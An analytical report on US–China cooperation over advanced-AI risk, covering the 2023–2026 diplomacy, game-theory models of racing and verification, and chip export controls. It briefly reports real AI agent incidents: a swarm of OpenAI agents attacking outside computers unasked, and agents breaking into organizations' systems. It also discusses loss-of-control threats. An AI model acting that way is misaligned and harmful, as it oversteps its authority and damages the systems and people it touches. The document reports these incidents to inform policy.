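# United States–China cooperation on the risks of advanced AI: shared evidence, red lines and verification

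## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China each want to lead in AI, but they are also trying to limit its most serious dangers together. As of early December 2026, they have put very little in writing. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping issued a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside its authorized limits. The two countries have not signed a treaty on AI risk, and neither has accepted a limit on what it may build.

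### The risks and the vocabulary

The dangers at issue fall roughly into misuse, military accident and loss of control. Misuse means that a terrorist group or criminal gang uses a capable AI model to do something it lacks the skill to do alone, such as designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid by cyberattack. A military accident could begin when armed forces hand more of their analysis to machines, because officers have less time to check a warning and a mistaken output on one side could draw a real response from the other. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, lists dangers of all three kinds in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, but in January 2026 he still placed harm from a system with its own aims "further ahead" than the rest.

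A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the other terms come from older diplomacy. A red line is an act, use or capability that the parties agree must not occur. Arms control means mutual limits on weapons or capabilities, usually binding and verified. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Sullivan points out that this is hard with AI because inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles, let alone work out everything an algorithm can do.

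A confidence-building measure requires much less. It is a voluntary, non-binding step that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret and accidents less likely to escalate. A telephone line between two capitals is the familiar example. Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. Prominent people from both countries have taken part in such talks on AI. Sullivan wants them to continue but thinks that nothing replaces direct contact between governments.

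By these definitions, everything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI is a confidence-building measure or a statement of intent, not arms control.

### From Woodside to Peru, 2023–2024

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced there that the two capitals needed an emergency line for AI, and that they authorized further diplomacy. The idea behind the incident channel of September 2026 therefore took almost three years to reach an official text.

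American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They soon turned the conversation to export controls, which restrict American sales of advanced technology such as AI chips to China. Beijing regards these controls as an effort to hold the country back.

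Accounts differ on why the Geneva meeting failed, and the answer affects what to expect of the present dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, which on their view each government could fix by sending senior officials and engineers together. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap", and that they found loss of control too abstract to bear on how China was using AI. If he is right, changing the delegations would not have saved the meeting. Both explanations are American, which is a reason for caution about either. Sullivan is more positive in his own article, where he writes that the meeting produced no significant results but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

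Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle is hardly controversial and required no concession from either side, yet Sullivan recalls that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Part of the difficulty was that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not agree with the United States without publicly disagreeing with Russia. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the diplomats bargained only over the timing and setting of the announcement, since each government already had its own reasons for the policy.

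### Mythos and the Beijing summit, spring 2026

Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue and found little interest. That changed when the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model had found previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic said that it would not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, alarm over Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in the programme through which it helped selected organizations protect their systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

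Even then, almost no US policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He told the Los Angeles Times that this was because they saw a winner-take-all race. A senior official said that the form of any channel, and how official it would be, had not been decided.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander quote both statements, which differ slightly because Guo named a format rather than the purpose Bessent had given.

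The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, although both used the word "stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" among promises to American workers, farmers and industry. Beijing treats the phrase as the framework for other business, including AI. When Guo spoke about the AI dialogue again in September, he presented it as part of building that relationship (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Because the dialogue is tied to the wider relationship, a serious dispute over something else could end it.

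Over the summer the dialogue was still only planned, and American specialists disagreed about what it should do. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted a limited form of arms control, with some constraints on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both proposals, argued for less. They wanted specialists from the two governments to meet regularly and share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions, and to leave red lines until there was some trust. They also allowed for a commitment to contact each other in urgent situations. The arrangement the leaders adopted in September comes closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's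 proposal.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

The trade negotiators did the preparatory work. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks, and the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

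Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the American wording. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese wording and lists AI seventh of eight items.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese Foreign Ministry list |
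|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
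| Term for the technology | The two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No agreement on a term |

The two governments' passages on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that the negotiators probably settled them together and let each government choose its own word for the technology. The one other difference is that one government wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", which would allow October, and the other wrote "in November". Both called it the "next" exchange, so they seem to count at least one earlier round, perhaps the talks in New York.

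The Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, caused a small dispute. Trump prefers it because "artificial means it's fake", he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that Beijing did not confirm this. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later, Guo referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

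This disagreement over wording is minor, but it could cause confusion in practice. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. An official who understood "SI incidents" in that sense might think the channel was irrelevant to an accident with an ordinary commercial model. The Chinese wording is less likely to be misread that way.

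The passages' omissions matter more than their wording. Neither passage defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted the day after the summit that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither names an office that would place or answer a call. They contain no red lines, no test result or amount of computing at which either government must act, and no provision for verification. The two governments were more exact on trade, where they named a sum, US$30 billion of goods in each direction, and a standing body, the Board of Trade, to deal with it.

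According to The Express Tribune, Bessent said future discussions could cover protocols for responding to critical threats, including autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This list is longer than the one he gave in May, and it brings back loss of control, the subject on which the Geneva talks had failed.

The two presidents described cooperation very differently. At the White House, Xi said that the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. A government can warn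 another of an accident without revealing how its best systems work. Comparing methods for testing those systems is more sensitive, and Trump's position limits what American officials can offer.

They also differ on who else should be involved. Guo said China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

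Some observers still saw value in the September result. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. For AI, that depends on whether working-level contact takes place.

### Shenzhen and the November session

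On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said part of the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

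Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is a noticeable change of language from 2024, when Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry, but it commits Beijing to nothing in particular. In the same readout, Trump keeps his own term, "super intelligence", which he lists with farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation.

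The readout contains nothing about a session of the AI dialogue or progress on the incident channel. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the Foreign Ministry gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding.

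The session due in November seems not to have taken place as a separate meeting, although officials may have met privately. Neither the Chinese readout nor the main press reports of the summit mention such a meeting, and in his speech beforehand Bessent tied the dialogue to the leaders' meeting. The Korea Times had guessed in September that this was what the "next exchange" meant. If so, both governments can claim to have kept their word, since the presidents met in November and talked about AI. But their hour together also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time to compare how each country tests its models.

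Trade again moved faster than AI. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it six days later along with plans for a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides may want quick results there to build trust. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan offered a less charitable explanation. Speaking of the year's three summits in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, he said Beijing's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The AI dialogue so far is consistent with either explanation.

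Export controls also became a source of dispute again. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised in July that the governments keep chips out of the AI talks, and McGuire, who wants tighter controls, agreed on this point. The presidents still discussed AI three days after the rules were issued, which is a better outcome than Geneva. But it is a weak test of whether cooperation can withstand a dispute over chips, because the technical exchange that such a dispute could disrupt had hardly begun.

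The G20 summit of major economies in Florida has so far produced no further agreement between the two countries on AI. It takes place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami, with new technologies among its main topics, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. Trump and Xi plan to meet there for the fourth time this year.

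## Why each side races, and what shared evidence could change

Trump and Xi both say that humans must stay in control of AI, but neither wants his own country's companies to slow down. Both may be sincere. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore argued in February that the two countries "face a prisoner's dilemma", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He wrote that both would be safer with restraint, but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. A small game with made-up numbers shows what this claim means and when it stops being true.

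### A race with numbers

Suppose each country chooses once between racing, which means building the most capable AI as fast as possible, and holding back to make each system safe. The winner of the race gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. If both hold back, each gains 5, since both get much of AI's benefit and neither faces a dominant rival. If both race, each wins half the time, so gains and losses average to zero. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which each country loses 100 points regardless of who was ahead. These values are illustrative, like every other input to the game below.

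The first case assumes that the danger is small. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if one country races alone and 4% if both race, because two racing countries cut more corners. A 2% chance of losing 100 points is an average loss of 2 points. The lone racer gets 10 − 2 = 8, while the country that held back gets −10 − 2 = −12. If both race, each gets 0 − 4 = −4. Each cell of the table lists the American result first.

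| Small danger (2% and 4%) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | −12, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, −12 | −4, −4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets −4 by racing and −12 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −4 each, although they would get 5 each if both held back. Trust does not solve it, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

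Now make the danger greater, with an 8% risk from a lone racer and a 15% risk from two.

| Greater danger (8% and 15%) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | −18, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −18 | −15, −15 |

Racing alone now has a payoff of only 2, so a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because −15 is better than −18. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one good and one terrible, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

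Once the risk of catastrophe from a lone racer passes 5%, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, because the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the extra gain from winning. If a second racer adds more than ten percentage points of risk, holding back is also better against a rival that races. For example, if the risk is 8% with one racer and 20% with two, a country facing a racing rival gets −20 if it races and −18 if it holds back, so holding back is best whatever the other side does.

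Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, have worked out a similar game in a preprint. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes their work. They also vary how far apart the two sides are and how sure anyone can be that the prize exists. They name four cases. In "Preemption" both sides race, and in "Trust" both would pause but fear betrayal. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

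Safety research makes a race less dangerous, but it can also make one more likely. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that he favours "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. In the game, that would lower the percentages. If the two countries are going to race anyway, cutting the risk from 15% to 4% raises each one's payoff from −15 to −4. If fear of the greater danger had been holding both of them back, the same research would make racing attractive again, and their payoffs would fall from 5 to −4. At present that fear is not restraining them, so Sheehan's advice is sound.

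### When only one side sees the danger

Suppose that American officials believe the higher figures and Chinese officials believe the lower ones. Chinese officials then see racing as their best choice whatever the United States does, so China races. American officials can predict this, so they compare −15 for racing with −18 for holding back, and they race too. Concern on one side alone therefore does not prevent the race. If the American officials are right about the figures, both countries end up with −15 when 5 was available. The result is the same if the beliefs are reversed.

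If the worried government simply says it is worried, its rival learns very little, because a government with no such worry would have a motive to say the same thing. An unworried government that talked its rival into holding back could race alone and get 8 instead of −4. Leia Wang, another Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that Beijing regards American calls for a slowdown as an effort "to assert its technological dominance". Chinese officials may be wrong about the motive, but a speech or an essay could not prove that to them. They would need evidence they can check themselves, such as a test that their own scientists can repeat.

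Both governments could reach the higher estimate separately and still race. If each kept its findings secret, each would go on assuming that the other believed the lower figures. It would then expect the other to race, and race too. Both sides need to see the same evidence, and each needs to know that the other has seen it and taken it seriously. A joint assessment would therefore be more useful than two national ones with the same content.

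Some signs suggest that Beijing's view of the danger has changed. CBS News reports that Xi warned explicitly of a "loss of control" in June and called in July for countries to work together to keep AI under human control. American officials can discount those speeches for the same reason that Chinese officials discount American ones.

### How much detection is enough

If the danger really is small, or if evidence fails to persuade, the countries are left in the prisoner's dilemma and need some other reason to keep a promise. Verification could give them one. Take the 2% and 4% figures again and suppose that both countries have agreed to hold back. One of them considers racing in secret. With probability *d* the other catches the breach in time to start racing too, which leaves both with −4. Otherwise the cheat races alone and gets 8. On average, cheating pays

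8(1 − *d*) − 4*d* = 8 − 12*d*.

Keeping the agreement yields 5, so cheating is no better than keeping it when 8 − 12*d* is at most 5, which means *d* is at least 25%.

Inspectors who miss most breaches might still meet the one-in-four requirement, but a breach counts as detected only if the country learns of it before its rival has won. False alarms raise the requirement. If honest conduct set off a mistaken accusation one time in ten, and the accusation restarted the race, keeping the agreement would be worth 4.1 instead of 5, and the necessary chance of detection would rise from 25% to about 33%. How to detect a secret training run is a technical question for later.

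The necessary chance of detection falls as the danger grows:

| Risk from one racer / two racers | Lone racer gets | Each gets if both race | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% / 2% | 9 | −2 | 36% |
| 2% / 4% | 8 | −4 | 25% |
| 4% / 8% | 6 | −8 | 7% |
| 5% / 10% | 5 | −10 | none |

Evidence of danger and verification can therefore partly substitute for each other. Two governments that both expect a serious risk can manage with fairly weak inspections, but governments that doubt the risk need strong ones. This is encouraging because an agreement would not need both perfect monitoring and perfect consensus.

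A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If the value of winning and the cost of losing both rise to 20, a lone racer gets 12 even at 8% and 15%. The prisoner's dilemma returns, and the agreement needs a detection rate of 26%. At 40 points, it needs 57%. Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". According to the New Indian Express, such statements put the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for any agreement. If the two men mean what they say, persuading them that the prize is smaller would help as much as persuading them that the danger is greater.

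### What the game leaves out

The game treats each country as one player who moves once. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead modelled several teams, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. They found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners on safety could put it in front.

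That result is a warning for anyone who wants the two governments to share evidence. Both sides can become more careful when they learn how AI systems fail, but less careful when they learn who is ahead. A detailed incident report may provide both kinds of information, since describing what a model did wrong often reveals what it can do.

The number of competitors also matters in practice. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses ground to domestic rivals long before it loses any to China. A government could at least slow all of its own companies at once.

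Leaders also have interests that differ from their country's. A politician or executive may get most of the glory or profit from winning but suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. If the person deciding counts a catastrophe as −20 instead of −100, racing alone at the 8% risk has a payoff of 8.4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns even though the public faces the same danger. Evidence alone would not fix that without domestic rules that hold decision-makers responsible for the damage.

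The game also treats the risk of disaster as fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. A country can also slow down somewhat without stopping, and the two sides will face this choice repeatedly. Repetition generally helps cooperation, because a country that values future cooperation has more to lose by cheating. It helps less if one side believes that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will no longer need to cooperate.

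The political scientist Robert Jervis described a related problem in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A state that arms itself purely for safety makes its neighbours less safe, and when they respond, everyone may end up worse off even though no one wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage and when other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. With frontier AI, the two are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software so that its owner can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's software.

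Brundage and Werner (2025) similarly argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, it might cut corners on safety, concentrate resources in one national champion or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. They did not think Beijing saw it that way in April 2025. They recommend that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority. In the game, such reassurance makes losing less terrible, so the country that fears losing has less reason to race.

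### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once reasoned much like a player in the first table. In January he called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

By September Amodei had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and during the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each leading company, having companies in democracies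 agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted "an extra year or two" to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability, but did not want companies to stop training them.

The American lead is essential to this plan. Amodei wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as CBS News quotes him, because the lead gives them "breathing room". To protect it, he wants restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, better defences against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation (training a new model on the outputs of someone else's), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also accepts that the size of the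 lead limits how far the democracies can slow down.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and only the United States delays its most dangerous systems by a year, China will get there three months earlier. The lead alone is therefore too short for the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants. The rest of the time would have to come from a wider lead, from Chinese companies having less American work to copy, or from China slowing down as well. This makes coordination with Beijing, Amodei's third step, more important than its place at the end of his list suggests.

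In the November essay, Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him. He would combine new domestic rules with chip controls and limits on China's use of foreign data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

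### The replies

The heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quickly expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that only China was happy about them, CBS News reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing rules into law would mean losing the race to China.

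Despite their difference in tone, Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, and both think a Chinese victory would be very bad. They differ mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should race in this game, and Trump's policy follows from that belief. Someone who puts the risk from a lone racer well above 5% should want a way for both countries to stop. Evidence about the risk could settle this disagreement in a way that arguments about patriotism or courage will not.

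Beijing's objection is different and harder to answer. CBS News reported that China's Foreign Ministry said "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. According to Alberto, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The essay lends these critics some support. The New Indian Express points out that it calls for the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead, and that it has three paragraphs on chips but one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

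A Chinese official might hesitate even if Amodei is completely sincere, as a change to the game shows. If the United States is far enough ahead to win 80% of races in which both take part, then at the 2% and 4% risks, mutual racing gives the United States 2 and China −10. China would still race, since holding back alone gives it −12. But the United States would now lose much less if an agreement collapsed. The chance of detection needed to deter the United States from cheating rises from 25% to 50%, while for China it falls to about 17%. A larger lead therefore makes the leader's promise harder for the other side to believe. An American government that wanted both a big lead and an agreement would have to accept more inspection of its own companies than it might think fair.

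Amodei's critics at home doubted his position for other reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic leads others to race by racing toward superintelligence itself to set a good example. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that humans cannot control. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to ask for proof of Amodei's claims about the risk, but it does not show that he is wrong. Casar's ban would meet the same difficulty with China as a slower pace would.

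In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in this dispute, that a lead in AI brings military domination. He grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would let it dominate militarily. He adds that energy, manufacturing and alliances count too. If he is right, the 10 points for winning are too many. Cutting them to 6, and the penalty for losing likewise, would make a lone racer's result 4 even at the 2% risk. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival that holds back, even if neither side changed its view of the danger.

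### How far ahead is the United States?

The estimates are hard to compare because people are measuring different things. Amodei's six to twelve months is a usual upper limit for models, so he and Trump, who claims at least a year, might disagree less than they seem to. Still, a cautious planner would not want to rely on Trump's number to justify slowing down. Brundage and Werner wrote in April 2025 only that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones "some number of months later", and that the gap had closed substantially in recent years.

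The gap looks far larger in hardware. Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Anthropic's policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that the democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. An analysis cited in the paper projects that the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

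Chinese companies' models are only months behind, even though the companies have so few chips of their own. Anthropic's explanation, as The Decoder summarizes it, includes smuggled chips and rented American computing power in foreign data centres. Brundage and Werner put more weight on skill, saying that the chip controls pushed researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek to get more out of limited hardware. Cutting off the rentals could widen the United States' lead if China depends on them, but would achieve less if Chinese engineers have learned to work with fewer chips.

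All of them have a stake in the answer, including Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies. A government deciding how long it could slow down without falling behind would need a better measurement than any of them offers. It would also have to be careful with the result, if Armstrong and his colleagues are right about how racers behave when they learn exactly where they stand.

### Chip controls as an obstacle and as a bargaining chip

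The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though not steadily, to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule of 16 November 2026 extends the controls from buying chips to renting them. According to its text, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

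The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule under which a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. The control still applies after the sale, so a data centre also needs permission if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

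The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* says that equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The two counts probably refer to different generations of chip, since newer chips each supply more computing power.

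The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's Foreign Ministry had already called the restrictions economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

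The US Treasury is responsible for both the pressure and the talks. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the lead official on the AI dialogue. He keeps the two apart in public. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the leaders' understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". VOA reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the rule was a response to a scandal at Nvidia. If Doshi is right, nobody designed the rule as leverage in the AI talks.

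The game partly supports McGuire's wish to tighten the controls and still talk to Beijing. Controls reduce China's chance of winning, and a country with a low enough chance does better by holding back even when its rival races. At the 2% and 4% risks, China's chance would have to fall below 10% before that happened, which would be very hard to achieve with controls alone. If Beijing were persuaded that the risks were 8% and 15%, a chance below 35% would be enough. The New Indian Express reports a similar result from the Leuven preprint, in which the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. But a laggard that openly admits its fear invites the leader to race on without it, so Chinese officials have a reason to hide any alarm they feel until they see that Washington shares it.

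Brundage and Werner are less hopeful about controls. They think the controls have slowed China's progress toward very powerful AI but won't stop it from getting there. On that view, the value of the controls depends on whether Washington uses the extra time to reach an agreement.

The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. In the original game, a concession that raised China's reward for keeping an agreement from 5 to 7 would cut the chance of detection needed to sustain it from 25% to about 8%. But an offer of more Nvidia H200s would probably win little restraint. Bessent said that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence and that China has ordered few of them, according to The Straits Times. Access to rented computing power may be worth more to Chinese companies. Washington could also cut off that access after a breach,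 whereas it could not take back chips already sold. China would still keep any model it had already trained on the rented chips.

For now Washington is moving the other way. Mint reports that Bessent told CNBC he expects no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports. Keeping chips off the AI agenda, as McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all advise, protects the talks from one quarrel, but it leaves American negotiators with little to offer Beijing except information and restraint of their own. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February to get a licence. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that the trade truce between the two countries is also due to expire in January.

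## What evidence of danger both governments could accept

Much more evidence of AI's dangers became available in 2026, mainly because AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into the computers of real organizations. Whether this evidence could persuade a suspicious rival depends on what kind of evidence it is and who holds the records.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Who controls access | Could a rival government check it? |
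|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | That a failure happens outside the laboratory | The developer, the victim and any companies in between | Partly, if the victim kept its own records |
| Tests of dangerous capability | What a model can do under set conditions | The developer, unless anyone can download the model | Yes for downloadable models; otherwise it must trust the tester |
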